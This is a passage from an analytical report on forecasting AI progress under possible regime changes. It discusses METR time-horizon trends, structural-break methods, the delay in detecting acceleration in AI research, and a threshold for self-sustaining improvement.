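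Experiments can measure λ and α in a young regime, before progress has settled. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning labour and compute to teams at random, using AI labour to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers raised the pace by 23 percent and doubling both raised it by 52 percent, λ would be 0.6 and α would be 0.5.

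Managers may guess badly, and experiments have limits too. Ho and Whitfill note that testing an algorithm at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Fishing-out is also hard to measure in a short experiment, because it appears only as improvements accumulate. Researchers could repeat the experiment soon after adopting a new paradigm and learn quickly whether λ or α had changed, but they would still have to wait to learn β.

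## How should forecasts allow for regime changes?

Every forecast based on past data assumes that some part of the past resembles the future. If regimes can change, which part the forecaster uses may affect the forecast more than any later step.

### The choice of window

METR's measurements of AI ability are a good example. A model's task horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times for the best models' horizons, each using data from a different starting date. The table extends each trend for two years from the November 2025 release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. The last two columns are illustrative arithmetic.

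| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

At forty hours a week, the slowest trend leads to tasks that take just under two weeks, and the fastest leads to tasks that take about nine months.

Most other problems with the series are smaller. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that older models changed less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the forecast by about one month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest. A later METR data file that Poleg charts, with models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days overall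 and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as before. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent.

The mix of tasks matters more, though still less than the choice of window. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would mean 100-fold growth in two years instead of 300-fold.

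Confidence intervals don't help much with that choice. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, but it assumes that one trend held throughout that period and doesn't account for the chance that the trend changes next year. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

The shortest window is best if the recent regime lasts, but it contains the fewest models, and the regime's early pace may be misleading for the reasons in the previous section. A longer window is better if the recent regime is about to end and the next one is likely to resemble the average of the past. Both choices assume something about how long regimes last, so neither is a neutral default.

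So far, the short window has given better forecasts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have horizons of about a work week. For September, when OpenAI began releasing that model, the fastest trend in the table would have predicted about 49 hours and the slowest about 14. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which would mean 100-fold growth in two years. The regime has lasted another nine months, but it could still end before those two years are up.

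### Drawing the next regime from past ones

Economists have a way to avoid choosing one window. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, forecast series that have changed abruptly before and may do so again. Their model divides the past into regimes, each with its own parameters, and treats those parameters as draws from one common distribution. It learns the distribution from the regimes observed so far. In simplified form, the forecast is

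(chance of no break) × (forecast if the current regime lasts) + (chance of a break) × (average forecast over possible new regimes)

The second part uses parameters drawn from the common distribution. This has the same structure as the switching model, except that Pesaran and colleagues estimate from data what the earlier sections had to assume. The older regimes still affect the forecast as evidence about what the next regime might be like, without the assumption that they describe the current one.

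They tested the method on US Treasury bill rates from 1947 to 2002, a period in which they found six breaks. It forecast rates outside the data used to fit it better than a range of alternative methods did. This is good evidence that allowing for future breaks can improve forecasts for a series with a long history of them.

AI progress has had too few regimes to support a precise forecast of the next one. Suppose progress on some index ran at 8 points a year in one regime and 15 in the next, and that the logarithms of such rates follow a bell curve whose average and spread are unknown. The standard 90 percent prediction interval for the next regime then runs from about a third of a point a year to about 340. If there were seven past regimes, and their log rates had the same average and spread as these two, the interval would run from about 4 points a year to 28.

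Prior assumptions, which Bayesian methods like this one use, could narrow the first interval, but with two regimes they would largely determine the result. For AI, the equation is therefore most useful for organising a forecast. Past arrival rates limit the chance of a break, so forecasters can use the record to give the first part a rough weight, but the record provides very little evidence about what follows a break.

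### How long a switch can go unnoticed

Waiting for a paradigm switch before updating the model works only if forecasters can recognise the switch in much less time than the takeoff takes.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives one measure of the delay in detecting a regime change. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its Capabilities Index, and the best fit put the break in April 2024. After the break, the top score rose about 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. The data run to December 2025, so at least 20 months passed between the break and the finding.

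Some delay in detecting a break is unavoidable because a change in a trend's slope has almost no effect at first. At these rates, the new trend line diverges from the old one by about 7 points a year. Three months after the break, the gap is less than 2 points, and Cunningham and colleagues note that two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by 1 point. A bigger change would show up sooner. If the pace had risen tenfold, the gap after three months would have been about 18 points, and anyone with access to the latest models would have noticed.

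Measurement noise makes it take longer to tell the trends apart. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate. METR's fastest and slowest trends, starting from the same point, would take about thirteen months to differ by that much. Data from several models can separate the trends sooner, but only if the tests still work. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. On the fastest trend, horizons would have passed 16 hours in April.

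The delay was similar for a second possible break, even though METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The full assessment came 13 months after October 2025.

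According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic published a lower estimate about six weeks before METR's report, putting the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Even that estimate came almost a year after the break.

With such delays, a forecaster who waited for a break in the trend would often recognise the new regime only after it had ended. In the 13-month stall example earlier in the report, AI takes over the research, software doubles 22 times and progress almost stops, all within the time that passed between the October break and METR's report. In Forethought's fastest runs, ten years of progress take four months.

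Public data can also make it hard to tell what kind of change has occurred. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. In the switching model, a single step would be a one-off jump in the level of software, while the alternative would be a lasting change in its growth rate. These lead to very different forecasts.

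The cause of a break matters just as much, because a faster trend doesn't prove that returns have changed. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If it is right, more research labour could explain most of the speed-up with no change of paradigm. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case comparing against that period would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

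Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's argument against three other explanations. A research breakthrough, a large hiring round or new data may have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it has lasted. The formula in the previous section suggests more caution about ruling out a breakthrough. With the same illustrative values, and with the index treated as a measure of software alone, a new paradigm that raised the pace to 2.4 times its long-run rate would produce an average of 1.9 times that rate over the first year, and the pace would still be 1.6 times the long-run rate at the end of the year. A one-year acceleration is therefore compatible with a fading burst. METR may have had evidence against this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check.

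Even people with good data may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold, though Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not.

Different measures of progress can disagree too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, the trend in benchmark scores could break without a comparable change in the research that drives a takeoff.

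Chan and colleagues propose that governments require AI companies to report standard indicators, including AI systems' share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency improvements. Regular reports would remove the part of the delay caused by secrecy, but forecasters would still have to wait for enough data to distinguish two trends.

### A warning sign with a moving threshold

One indicator could in principle give a warning before progress visibly accelerates: the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index. Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15 percent threshold for it from this condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

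(return to research) × (gain in research productivity per point) × (points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Efficiency is measured here on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a 2.7-fold improvement. Each unit adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, an estimate based on how models' scores relate to their training compute. If the return to research is 1, the gain per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

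The threshold is easier to understand in doublings. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At a return of 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort, so those 4.5 points have to make AI useful enough to double research productivity. A compounding gain of about 15 percent per point is enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period didn't clearly show any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 percent per point if spread evenly over the 16 points, well below the threshold.

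But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. In their example, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain had risen steadily from zero over the 16 points, it would average 9 percent but would have reached about 17 percent by the end, which is above the threshold. This is only an illustration, since no one has measured how the gain changed.

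Newer reports leave the question open. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff with access to its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. If that doubling came from fewer than 4.5 points of improvement and research productivity rose as much as the staff believed, Anthropic would be past the threshold. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

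A change of regime could move both the threshold and the gain, which is the number of points each doubling of efficiency adds. A higher return to research lowers the threshold, so a new paradigm could make existing AI systems good enough for a self-sustaining acceleration without any improvement in them. If the return fell to 0.6, the threshold would rise to about 26 percent, and an acceleration already under way could end.

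The gain per point may change because AI systems could be much better at one kind of research than another. Systems trained on years of work with language models might help less with an unfamiliar method, at least at first. Or a new paradigm might depend on experiments that are cheap to run and easy to check, which would suit AI well. A company that tracked only the gain could miss a fall in the threshold, so it would need to re-estimate both whenever it suspected a switch. The return is harder to estimate quickly, because the usual method is least reliable early in a regime.

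### The case for a constant r

These difficulties are also an argument for simple models. A model with a constant r has few parameters, and readers can redo the calculation themselves. Anyone who doubts Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold acceleration can see which number to change and how that changes the forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also states the condition behind a much more dramatic result. She writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Readers who doubt that it will compound can discount that result.

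To add paradigm switches to a takeoff model, the modeller has to choose a clock, an arrival rate, the size of any jump in software, the share of fishing-out that carries over, and distributions for the new r and the new ceiling. Nobody can estimate most of these from two or three past switches. A modeller could produce almost any takeoff with plausible values, and readers would struggle to tell which choice was responsible.

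Extra flexibility can also make predictions worse. METR's researchers compared several ways of fitting the relationship between a task's length and an AI model's chance of completing it. One version estimated a separate slope for each model, and another used one slope for all of them. The single-slope version predicted results on unseen tasks best, which suggests that estimating the extra slopes added more noise than information. AI forecasters are closer to METR's situation than to that of Pesaran and colleagues, who had a long series of interest rates with six breaks, enough data to benefit from a more complex model.

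Leaving paradigm switches out of a model amounts to setting their arrival rate to zero, and the history of AI gives little support for that value. A simple model is useful for calculating what happens if the current regime lasts, but it can't show how likely that is. Forecasters can estimate that probability separately, using only one or two additional numbers.

### Writing the forecast

A forecast should start by stating the regime it assumes: the period the data come from, the value of r, how r changes as software improves, and where the ceiling is. It should then present its main results as conditional on no regime switch, as Chan and colleagues do with their tenfold acceleration.

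The next step is to add the chance of a switch, which can be useful even without a model of what follows it. Suppose AI will take over AI research in two years and new regimes arrive at 0.14 a year, the rate since 2012. The chance that today's regime lasts until then is about 76 percent. Forethought gives an 18 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year. If that figure holds only in the current regime, the overall chance is between 14 percent (0.76 × 18), if no switch leads to such a year, and 38 percent, if every switch does. At 0.5 new regimes a year, the range widens to between 7 and 70 percent. These bounds illustrate the method and leave out switches during the takeoff, but they show how much of the forecast depends on factors other than r.

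To narrow the range, a forecaster has to specify what a switch would do. As a simple example based on the METR series, suppose that horizons now double every 89 days, that at most one switch happens in two years, and that a switch is equally likely to change the doubling time to 196 days or to 40 days. The 40-day figure is arbitrary, chosen to make the speed-up about as large as the slowdown.

| Switches per year | No switch, so 300-fold growth | Less than 100-fold growth | More than 1,000-fold growth |
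|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.14 | 76% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 24% | 28% |

The median is 300-fold in every row, the same as without switches, so a forecaster who published only the median would hide the whole effect of allowing for switches. The average is also a poor summary, because a few early speed-ups dominate it. With 0.14 switches a year, the average is about 6,000-fold, and only 7 percent of outcomes exceed that.

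For this reason, forecasts should report the tails separately, with the assumption behind each. In this example, the chance of more than 10,000-fold growth is about 6 percent at the middle arrival rate, but all of it depends on the assumed doubling time of 40 days after a favourable switch, and with a doubling time of 60 days the chance is zero.
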